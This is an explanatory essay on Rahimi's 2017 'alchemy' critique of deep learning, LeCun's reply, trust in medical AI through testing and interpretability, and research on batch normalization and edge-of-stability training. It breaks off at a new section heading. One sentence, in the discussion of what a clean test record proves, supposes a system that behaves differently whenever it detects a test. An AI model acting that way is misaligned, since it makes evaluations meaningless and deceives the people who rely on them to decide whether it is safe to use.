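# Ali Rahimi's "alchemy" critique of machine learning: trust in deployed systems and AI safety

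## What Rahimi said in 2017 and what he meant by rigour

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, presented the alchemy critique of machine-learning research at the field's main conference in December 2017. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for it. Rahimi argued that researchers had become very good at making such programs work but could not explain why they worked, and he called this "alchemy". He thought it was no longer harmless, because society had begun to rely on the programs in health care and public debate. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, objected the next day, and the two debated it publicly.

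The dispute was mostly about deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear operation, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) puts their number at millions or even trillions.

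Training a network means adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the examples. This requires a loss function, a formula that gives higher numbers for worse guesses. The University of Ottawa's *Great Algorithms Lecture 2* (2025) introduces the idea with the equation 2x = 3. One suitable loss is (2x − 3)², which reaches zero only at x = 3/2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly subtracts from x the slope of the loss multiplied by a fixed number called the step size. Starting from x = 0, where the slope is −12, a step size of 0.1 moves x to 1.2, then to 1.44, then to 1.488, and its distance from 3/2 shrinks to a fifth at every step. In a neural network, gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at once. The gradient is the list of their slopes, and backpropagation computes it.

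Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, observes that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, whereas a physicist always has to worry about how a model differs from the material object. People still can't predict how a neural network will behave because the network is so complicated.

### The speech

Rahimi was speaking as a prizewinner at the 2017 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), which drew about 8,000 people to Long Beach, California. He and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had won the Test of Time award for a 2007 paper. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* presents a faster way to train kernel machines, which work from a measure of similarity between pairs of examples. The method maps the data at random into a space with few dimensions, where ordinary inner products approximate the original similarities,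 and then runs fast linear methods on the result. Rahimi and Recht also proved bounds on how close the approximation is.

The two wrote the acceptance speech together, and Rahimi delivered it. He said he missed the reviewers of 2007, whom he called the "rigor police". He then described what the field had become.

Rahimi began by saying that alchemy worked, and he credited alchemists with inventing metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and modern glass-making. He added that they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure disease with leeches. A craft can therefore produce useful things for centuries while relying on a false theory, so their usefulness is poor evidence that the theory is true.

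Rahimi thought that how much this matters depends on what people are building. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes the blog-post version of his speech: "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine". But he said machine learning was now used in "systems that govern health care and our participation in civil debate", and he wanted to live in a world whose systems rest on "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge and not on alchemy".

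On stage he used slightly different words. Synced's *NIPS* (2017), an AI news outlet's report from the conference, quotes him as speaking of systems that "mediate our civic dialogue" and adding "we influence elections", which is not in the published passage. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), a second report four days later, gives the clause as "We would influence elections", which describes a possibility rather than a present fact. The published text is the safer guide to what he and Recht meant to claim.

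The last step of the argument is the weakest, because Rahimi said what kind of world he would like to live in without arguing that thorough testing of a medical system would fall short of what patients need. He also didn't say whether the "verifiable knowledge" should be about the particular system in the hospital or the methods that produced it. His examples of harm were health care, public debate and elections, and he didn't mention AI systems escaping human control.

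### The network that stalls

Rahimi spent much of the talk on gradient descent. His main example was a two-layer linear network, about the simplest network with layers. It has no nonlinear operation, so an input x is multiplied by one matrix of weights and then another, and the output is W₂W₁x. The product W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, so if the training examples are generated by a matrix A, any pair of layers whose product equals A fits them perfectly. Gradient descent made quick progress on this problem and then seemed to stop, even though it had not reached a local minimum, a point where any small change to the weights increases the error.

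The difficulty lies in the condition number of the problem, the ratio between the direction in which the matrix stretches its input most and the direction in which it stretches it least. A bowl in two variables shows how a large ratio slows gradient descent down. Let the loss be

f(x, y) = ½x² + ½(1/100,000)y²

so that the curvature is 1 along x and 1/100,000 along y, which gives a condition number of 10⁵. The slope along x is x itself, and the slope along y is y/100,000. With a step size of 1, the first step takes x to exactly zero. It takes y to 0.99999y. Somebody who started at x = y = 1 and watched only the loss would see it drop by a factor of about 100,000 in one step and then lie flat, and might well conclude that training had finished. But y has barely moved. The error in that direction shrinks by a factor of 0.99999 a step, and cutting it a hundredfold takes ln(100)/0.00001 steps,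 or about 460,000.

Even with a better step size, the method is slow. Hardt's *the zen of gradient descent* (2013) shows that, for a smallest curvature ℓ and a largest curvature L, a step size of 2/(ℓ + L) multiplies the error by (L − ℓ)/(L + ℓ) at each step. In the bowl above, that ratio is roughly 0.99998, so the number of steps falls to about 230,000. A step size above 2 would make x overshoot by more each time, and the loss would grow without bound. Strang's MIT lecture *Gradient Descent* reaches the same ratio (up to its sign) for a bowl with curvatures 1 and b.

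The bowl demonstrates only the slowing. In Rahimi's network, unlike in the bowl, the two layers multiply each other, so the curvature changes during training. Still, the bowl makes his complaint easier to understand. From a flat loss curve alone, a practitioner cannot tell whether the network has learned all it can or the method has become extremely slow.

### What the authors added a week later

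Many people also misunderstood the speech, and on 11 December 2017 Rahimi and Recht published *An Addendum to Alchemy*. They explained that they had used "alchemy" to mean a methodology that produces practical results, not as a pejorative. They also admitted that the phrase "rigor police" had backfired. They had meant an inner voice that asks whether you would dare to present an argument to a few particularly strict colleagues.

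Rahimi and Recht clarified that the main ingredient of rigour, for them, is "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks (standard tests on which research groups compare scores) or trying things until something works. They wanted experiments of the kind physicists do, which change a single thing under controlled conditions to explain a puzzling effect. They denied asking anyone to slow innovation, but they asked for more effort in justification and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

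David Abel, a doctoral student at Brown University, took notes at the conference, and KDnuggets' *NIPS 2017 Key Points & Summary Notes* (2017) reproduces his view that Rahimi was calling for rigour more than for theory. Abel also recorded an example of poor rigour from another talk there, in which Joelle Pineau compared two reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and reward, on the same task. The first method won by a statistically significant margin with one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and the second did with a different seed. A winner chosen from a single seed would therefore have been meaningless, and researchers could discover this by running more seeds, without needing a theorem.

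The addendum also corrected one of Rahimi's three examples of tiny software changes making training unstable. The cause was an ordinary bug. A change in rounding had raised a setting of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from 0.999 to 1, which makes the program divide by zero. In the other two examples, which remained valid, changing the order in which the computer adds numbers was enough to make gradient descent reach a dramatically different solution.

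A colleague also objected that the stalling network used a condition number of 10²⁰. The objection was fair, since ordinary double-precision arithmetic carries only about sixteen digits and rounding error might have caused the stalling. Rahimi and Recht reran the example at 10⁵, saw similar behaviour and published the code. The example therefore remained valid, but a small linear network is not enough by itself to establish how often large practical networks stall for the same reason.

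They made a different claim about large networks, which was that practitioners adjust the design of a model until gradient descent or Adam can fit it. The models in use are therefore the ones that suit these methods, and training them with a faster method may give worse results on new data. If that is right, new methods should struggle to displace Adam, and so far they have. The slides of a 2026 tutorial at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, list a 2020 comparison in which newer methods consistently failed to beat Adam. They also list a 2024 contest in which, in one category, the only method to beat standard Adam was Adam with different step sizes. This does not settle the matter, as Adam may simply be very good. The slides also quote Recht as sceptical that optimization theory "helps us do anything", which is consistent with his earlier request for experiments.

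Near the end of the addendum, Rahimi and Recht mention a growing body of work on ethics, fairness, interpretability and safety, and call it "equally important". They thus treat safety as a concern separate from their own programme. They do not say that better experiments on gradient descent would make any deployed system safer, and they do not define "safety".

Later distinctions between kinds of rigour help clarify what Rahimi wanted. Nguyen separates conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (reliable performance in use), and argues that modern deep learning has put operational rigour first. In those terms, Rahimi was worried about operational rigour and prescribed more epistemic rigour. Blodgett, Balayn and Barocas (2025) argue in *Rigor in AI* that AI researchers define rigour far too narrowly, as the correct use of mathematical,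 statistical and computational methods. They want it to also cover, among other things, the norms that shape the work and how well the evidence supports the inferences. Controlled experiments would help assess the inferences, but not whether a hospital ought to have a given system at all.

### LeCun's reply and Rahimi's answer

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He first argued from history that engineers almost always build things before theorists explain them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the computer before computer science. He explained that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He compared blaming the field for its missing theory to criticising James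 Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later worked out the limits of what such engines can do.

LeCun also warned against repeating an earlier mistake. Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, which can have many low points instead of one, so nobody could guarantee that training would converge. According to LeCun, this led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, even though the networks already worked well in practice. He compared this to searching for lost car keys under the street light because the light is better there. The methods he mocked included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the prize. LeCun wrote that if Rahimi disliked the state of understanding, he should work on it.

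The warning applies to anyone who would forbid methods that lack a theory, but Rahimi and Recht were not proposing that. The history is good evidence that invention need not wait for theory, but a list of successful machines does not show how people who relied on them fared before the theory arrived. In some fields, the arrival of theory also changed the standard of practice. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, likens cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman to alchemy.

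Rahimi replied within about six hours in *Response to Yann LeCun* and conceded a good deal. He wrote that alchemical approaches are important because they speed researchers up and fix immediate problems. Moritz Hardt had told him a year earlier to fix what he disliked, but he had found the task overwhelming for a small group, and the talk was a plea for help. He saw the problem as one of pedagogy. Somebody like LeCun has run so many experiments that he knows intuitively what will work, while a newcomer sees only entire models, with no small building blocks to learn from. Rahimi wanted experts to pass on what they know as "simple experiments, simple theorems".

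LeCun accepted the point about teaching but, Synced reported, thought neural networks might have no simple theorems of their own, for the same reason that the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under mutual gravity, has no analytical solution. He may be right, but astronomers compute such orbits very accurately and understand a lot about them, so the lack of a neat formula does not rule out the other half of Rahimi's request.

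Yiran Chen of Duke University tried to make peace by saying that their positions were compatible, because Rahimi meant that deep learning lacks a clear explanation and LeCun meant that it solves problems regardless. This seems correct as a description of the quarrel over research, but it leaves out the health-care passage. LeCun did not mention medicine or elections in his reply, and Rahimi did not bring them up again in his answer. Within a day, an argument about what society can safely rely on had turned into one about how researchers should work and teach.

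### *Winner's Curse?* and the two black boxes

The next spring, D. Sculley, Rahimi and their co-authors took the argument about research practice further in *Winner's Curse?*, a short position paper for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations in Vancouver. They argued that results in machine learning had improved faster than experimental standards, and that in some cases this had slowed progress. They also looked at the incentives behind this.

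The title alludes to auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Something similar can happen with benchmarks. Suppose a group tries twenty equally good versions of a method, luck moves each score up or down by about half a point, and the group publishes the best result. On average, that result will be nearly a point above the true value.

Live Science describes two of the modest remedies. Researchers should delete a new algorithm's components one at a time to see whether the program still works, and they should run basic sanity tests on its results. The first test, called ablation, is a good example of the simple experiments Rahimi had been asking for. He held that many algorithms carry additions that do nothing, and that some perform better without them. Ablation can show that a component matters, but it does not explain why.

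Sculley has continued to work on the subject. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe the evaluation of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, as at a crisis point. Part of their reason is new since 2018, when a careful researcher could at least count a system's errors. A generative system accepts almost any input and can return almost any output, and often there is no single correct answer to score it against.

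Around the time of the Vancouver paper, Rahimi also drew a distinction that much of the earlier coverage had missed. Synced had presented his complaint as the black-box problem, meaning that researchers often cannot say why a model gives a particular output for a particular input. According to Live Science's summary of Matthew Hutson's article in *Science*, Rahimi was distinguishing that problem from a whole field being a black box, which happens when its members do not understand the techniques they use to build AI systems.

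People can understand a technique without understanding a system built with it, and vice versa. The random features method has bounds on how well it approximates a kernel, so its users understand the technique fairly well. But a model trained with it may still combine thousands of random features, and a doctor who wanted to know why it had flagged a patient would get no usable reason. Conversely, trial and error might produce a rule short enough to read on one page, with nobody able to say why the search found that rule and not a worse one. Rahimi's experiments and theorems address the field's understanding of its techniques, not the doctor's question about a particular system.

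## Whether test results are enough to trust a system nobody understands

In the speech, Rahimi also said he was content to fly in an airplane he only vaguely understood. This seems to conflict with his wish for health care to rest on verifiable knowledge. If a passenger can reasonably trust an airplane without understanding it, a patient could presumably trust a diagnostic program the same way.

Airline passengers who don't understand the airplane can rely on people who do. Engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear, and they know in advance when the airplane shouldn't fly. Rahimi complained that in machine learning even the experts lack this knowledge, which leaves only a system's record in tests and in use as a reason to trust it. LeCun included the airplane in his list of inventions that came before their theory, but people who flew before the theory existed took risks that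 no airline passenger would accept today.

### The debate of 7 December 2017

Later that week, LeCun argued the point in person at a symposium that Rich Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, had helped to organise (*Interpretable Machine Learning*, edited by Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017). LeCun, Caruana and Patrice Simard debated whether machine learning needs interpretability, the ability to explain what a trained model computes internally (*Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, conference programme, 2017).

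LeCun argued that people don't need to understand a system to trust it, because testing is what matters in the end. He pointed to medicine, where drugs go through trials in stages, beginning with animals, and where doctors used aspirin long before anybody knew how it worked. Caruana answered that people can find some faults in a test only if they can read the model. LeCun conceded only that the testing has to be careful.

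He has kept to this view. Cassan's *AI in Healthcare*, a summary of a 2023 discussion hosted by the medical-software company Nabla, quotes him as saying that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is". He added that people trust a taxi driver's brain without being able to explain it. This comparison is weaker than the one with aspirin. An examiner can license a driver after a short test because the driver shares eyesight, common sense and a fear of crashing with every earlier driver. A neural network shares no such background with its testers, so a short test is much weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

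### The pneumonia case

Caruana's example came from a large project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature of a patient a single weight. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

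The team nevertheless decided not to use the neural networks on patients, because of what a less accurate model had learned from the same data. That model produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

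An example with invented numbers shows why an ordinary test would have missed the danger. Suppose that 10% of other pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of asthmatics do, because asthmatics get intensive care. Without it, 25% of them would die. A model trained on the hospitals' records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics. The team tests it on the records of 200 more asthmatics from the same hospitals, who also received intensive care, and finds that 10 died, as predicted. The hospitals then start sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. The next 200 asthmatics go home, and 50 die instead of 10.

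More test patients from these hospitals would only confirm the 5% more precisely. The decision depends on how often asthmatics would die if doctors sent them home, but the records contain almost no such patients, so the test measures how often asthmatics die when doctors treat them as usual.

A randomized trial, in which chance decides whose care the model guides, would have exposed the problem, so the case doesn't refute LeCun, who had clinical trials in mind. But the trial would have exposed it through the deaths of participants, while reading the rule exposed it without harming anyone. The project was choosing its models for just such a trial.

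Caruana and colleagues also knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they had no way of knowing what else needed repair. This caution turned out to be justified. Two decades later, they trained a readable model on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. It has the form

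g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which effects add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one of the patient's 46 features, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can look at any of these and redraw it. The new model showed the asthma pattern again, but it also gave patients with a history of chest pain or with chronic lung disease a lower risk, presumably for the same reason. Caruana believes that the old neural network had learned patterns of this kind too, and that nobody had noticed.

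The readable model reached an AUC of 0.857 on the 4,352 test patients, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, and Caruana says it was as accurate as the neural networks of the 1990s. In this case, the team gave up no accuracy by using a model it could read. This may not carry over to medical images, because a single pixel doesn't mean anything to a doctor the way a patient's age or heart rate does.

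### Medicine's own unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for LeCun's side in 2019. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarises his argument. Medicine and deep learning both produce powerful tools before anybody understands why they work, so AI should face the same standard of evidence as other treatments, preferably randomized trials. On this view, a system that meets the standard should not be rejected for being opaque.

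London also held that explanations in medicine are often false, and that believing them has hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent a recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Where causal knowledge is this patchy, a good trial is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it may be harming patients.

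London argued that the pneumonia model was right about the risk under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had validated. Caruana similarly says that an insurer setting prices would want to keep the asthma pattern, while a hospital deciding whom to admit would have to remove it. They disagree about how anyone would notice that the data and the decision don't match. London trusts careful thought about what a dataset can support. The pneumonia project is only one case, but it favours Caruana. Its team included doctors, yet they noticed the mismatch only after a readable rule had appeared, and they missed the problem with chest pain for about twenty years.

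Grote's main objection to London is that trial results for AI transfer less well than those for drugs. A drug that worked in a trial with a representative range of patients will often work in another hospital (though philosophers of science dispute how far even this holds). A model may fail in another hospital in the same city because that hospital has different cameras, patients or ways of labelling data. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the system could not grade. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on.

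He thinks transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new patients, and that larger and more varied training data would help too. But reading a model can reveal that it relies on something irrelevant. Grote describes models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, many of which turned out to depend on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

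In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski examine London's comparison of AI systems to drugs. Both work by association, without much theory and in ways that nobody can fully follow. Experience has shown that randomized trials work for drugs in spite of these properties, so the fact that AI shares them doesn't mean that trials will work for AI. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore think that drug testing can inspire methods for AI but that nobody should copy it exactly.

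They want to borrow the idea that drug development yields information as well as a substance. By the end, researchers know the dose, the schedule, the kinds of patient to treat and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. An AI system should come with a comparable account of its intended users, its equipment, its training data, the trade-offs it makes between different errors and the decision it is meant to support. A hospital could then check whether its situation falls within the system's limits.

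Most of this information doesn't require anyone to look inside the model, but one of their examples does. Suppose a program diagnoses Covid-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell, and the virus then mutates so that these symptoms become less common. The program will get worse, and its users can anticipate this only if they know which symptoms it relies on. They still need to test the program, but if they understand it, they can tell when a new test is needed.

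### What a clean test record proves

Rahimi's co-author Recht has since argued that confidence in predictions comes from evaluation and not from proof. Recht (2025) revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that simple statistical rules predict better than experienced clinicians, and argues that this is true "almost by definition" when predictions are scored by average accuracy. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients with the same recorded features recover. A rule that predicts recovery for all of them is right 70 times. A clinician who predicts recovery for a random 70 is right only about 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). To beat the rule, a clinician has to know something that isn't in the record. Recht accepts that such systems are useful as decision support, but he warns that they erode expertise and take over judgments that people ought to make at their own discretion.

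Even a perfect test score cannot rule out rare failures. If a system fails on each case with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A system that handles 3,000 test cases without a failure may therefore still fail once in 1,000 cases, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million clean trials. Rare failures can matter a great deal, and the organisers of the 2017 symposium gave this as a reason for studying interpretability. For self-driving cars, according to NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, black-box models "will not suffice", because people need ways of understanding "their rare but costly mistakes".

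The bound also holds only if the cases in use resemble those in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 test patients were pregnant, a clean record on those 30 would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% among pregnant patients, and a maternity ward could learn very little from the other 2,970. A system that behaved differently whenever it detected a test would completely violate the assumption that use resembles the test.

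Even a large, representative test can leave open which of several models a developer has built. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) and illustrated it with a simple model of an epidemic. At first, infections grow roughly as e^((β − γ)t), where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate of recovery. Early growth therefore depends only on the difference between β and γ. Infections grow at the same early rate with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day as with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, so the two versions can't be distinguished by testing them on early data. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 9%.

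D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained several copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost equally on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A developer who had run only the standard test would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another, and might have shipped one that did poorly on the new camera. Extra tests with new cameras would catch this fault, but only if someone thought to run them.

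### Two systems in use

Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in a large share of American hospitals, built a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They applied the model to the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63. At the usual alarm setting, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

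The model was a form of logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. It was a black box to hospitals mainly because it was proprietary, so its failure is poor evidence against deep learning. It is hardly evidence against testing either, because an independent test exposed the failure. The problem was that hospitals were already using the model by then.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first, so the figures from 2021 don't describe the current product. A 2024 Michigan study of the original version, by Kamran and colleagues, helps explain what had gone wrong. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of the model's apparent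 accuracy seems to have come from the actions of the doctors it was supposed to warn. As with asthma, the records contained the effects of treatment as well as the disease.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI system for breast-cancer screening in the way LeCun and London recommend. It randomly assigned women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Ratti and Zuchowski cite the early results from about 80,000 women, in which screening with AI detected cancers at a similar rate with much less work for radiologists.

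Some cancers would never have caused harm, so detecting more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings and which screening may have missed. Among roughly 106,000 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

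This is good evidence that a hospital can be justified in using a system that nobody can fully explain. But it covers only one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, so Grote's worry about the next hospital remains. A radiologist also looked at every image, which matters because *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. It is less clear how much protection the radiologist provides, since Grote cites studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled clinicians.

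Few systems have been tested in a trial like MASAI. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates many clinical models as medical devices, but the cardiologist Eric Topol complained in the 2023 discussion with LeCun that many of the algorithms it had cleared lacked solid evidence. Hospitals do not always check the models themselves, either. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked it for bias.

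## Efforts to explain deep learning and to read trained models

A hospital that checks a model on its own patients learns how often the model is wrong, but not why. Researchers in two fields look for the reasons. The science of deep learning is the study of why training methods work, which Rahimi complained that nobody knew. Interpretability, the subject of much of the discussion of AI safety, is the study of what a particular trained model computes.

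### Batch normalization

One of Rahimi's examples in the speech was batch normalization, a technique that most neural networks used by then. Ioffe and Szegedy had introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015). Developers usually train a network on small batches of examples. Suppose that one unit in a layer outputs the numbers y₁, …, yₘ for the m examples in a batch, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Batch normalization replaces each of them with

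zᵢ = γ(yᵢ − μ)/σ + β

where training adjusts γ and β along with the weights. If the unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8, then μ is 5 and σ is about 2.24, so the fraction comes to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the earlier layers then change so that the unit outputs 20, 40, 60 and 80, the fraction comes to the same four numbers as before.

Every update to a network's early layers changes the inputs to its later layers, which then have to adjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and thought that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it. The explanation is plausible, and most of the field accepted it, but Rahimi objected that nobody had shown it to be true.

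Within six months of the speech, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea that batch normalization helps training by stabilizing the inputs to later layers, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They cited the speech and thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it followed by random noise that shifted and stretched each unit's outputs differently at every step. The inputs to later layers were less stable in the noisy version than in the one without batch normalization, so the noisy version should have trained worst if stability were what mattered. Instead, it trained almost as well as the version with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one without. The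 same noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

Because the mean and spread of the inputs may be the wrong thing to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update, which is closer to what "having to adjust" means. Networks with batch normalization often had more shift by this measure than networks without it. In a 25-layer linear network, the version without batch normalization had almost no shift throughout training but still performed far worse than the version with it.

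Their own explanation was that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. A gradient is accurate only near the point where the program computed it. On a smooth surface it stays accurate for longer, so training can take larger steps. When they moved along the gradient early in training, it changed far less with batch normalization, by a factor of nearly 100. They also proved a bound. Let g be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to a unit's m outputs in the plain network, and let ŷ be the normalized outputs. With batch normalization, the squared length of the corresponding list is at most

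(γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − (Σgᵢ)²/m − (Σgᵢŷᵢ)²/m)

The two subtracted terms are never negative, so the bracket is at most ‖g‖². But the factor in front exceeds 1 whenever γ is larger than σ, and then the bound may be no improvement. Santurkar and colleagues answer that σ tends to be large in practice, so the theorem explains the speed-up only when combined with that observation.

*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another explanation. Doubling all the weights that feed into a unit doubles both its outputs and their standard deviation, so the normalized result doesn't change. Only the direction of the weights matters, and γ sets the scale. Training might be faster because it can adjust direction and scale independently.

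### Training at the edge of stability

Three years later, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) cast doubt on the smoothness explanation by measuring the sharpness of the loss surface during training. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the surface curves most. In a bowl with loss ½Sx², where S is the sharpness, a gradient descent step with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a sharpness of 210, the factor is −1.1, and x grows more than a hundredfold in magnitude in 50 steps. Textbook analyses of gradient descent therefore assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

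Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks on all the examples at every step and found that the sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered there or just above. The loss went up and down between steps but fell in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability and found it in several kinds of image classifier and in a small language model. In one experiment, of the kind Rahimi and Recht had asked for, they reduced the step size partway through training, which raised 2/η from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new value.

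The sharpness settled at 2/η with or without batch normalization, which also counts against the smoothness explanation. Part of the earlier evidence depended on the distance over which the gradient was measured. In the linear network, Santurkar and colleagues had measured how the gradient changes over a distance 30 times as long as the training steps. When Cohen and colleagues measured it over the actual step, the advantage of batch normalization disappeared. They think smoothness at the longer distance may still explain why batch normalization allows larger steps. Their results strictly apply only to training on all the examples at once, so they don't refute the explanation for ordinary training. Nobody has settled why batch normalization works, and researchers were still studying its effects in linear models in 2026 (*A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*).

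According to textbook reasoning, training at the edge of stability should fail. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on Damian's earlier explanation of why it doesn't. A simple example is the loss ½sx², where the curvature s is now a parameter that training can change. The slope along s is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the bowl, so gradient descent lowers s whenever x is swinging, and wider swings lower it faster. With a step size of 0.01 and x at 20, one step lowers s by 2. Once s is below the stability limit, the swings shrink. Something similar happens in a real network, but the usual analysis misses it because it approximates the loss surface as a bowl of fixed curvature.

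Cohen and colleagues then averaged out the swings to get a smooth path, the "central flow", which follows the gradient with an added pull towards lower sharpness. They derived it informally, but it accurately predicts the averaged loss curves of practical networks. The loss along this path falls steadily even when the actual loss jumps up and down, so it shows progress that a practitioner cannot see in the raw curve. The method also covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum (momentum carries part of each step over into the next).

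The central flow describes training on all the examples at once, which almost nobody does in practice. Several papers try to account for training in small batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a formula for how far the noise from small batches keeps the sharpness below 2/η. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), the effect of momentum depends on the batch size. At a momentum setting of 0.9, a related measure of curvature levels off at about 0.2/η in small batches, while in large ones it approaches the full-batch limit, 3.8/η for the standard form of momentum. It is less clear why sharpness rises at all. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that influential earlier work assumed the rise without specifying a mechanism.

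### The case for a theory and the defence of alchemy

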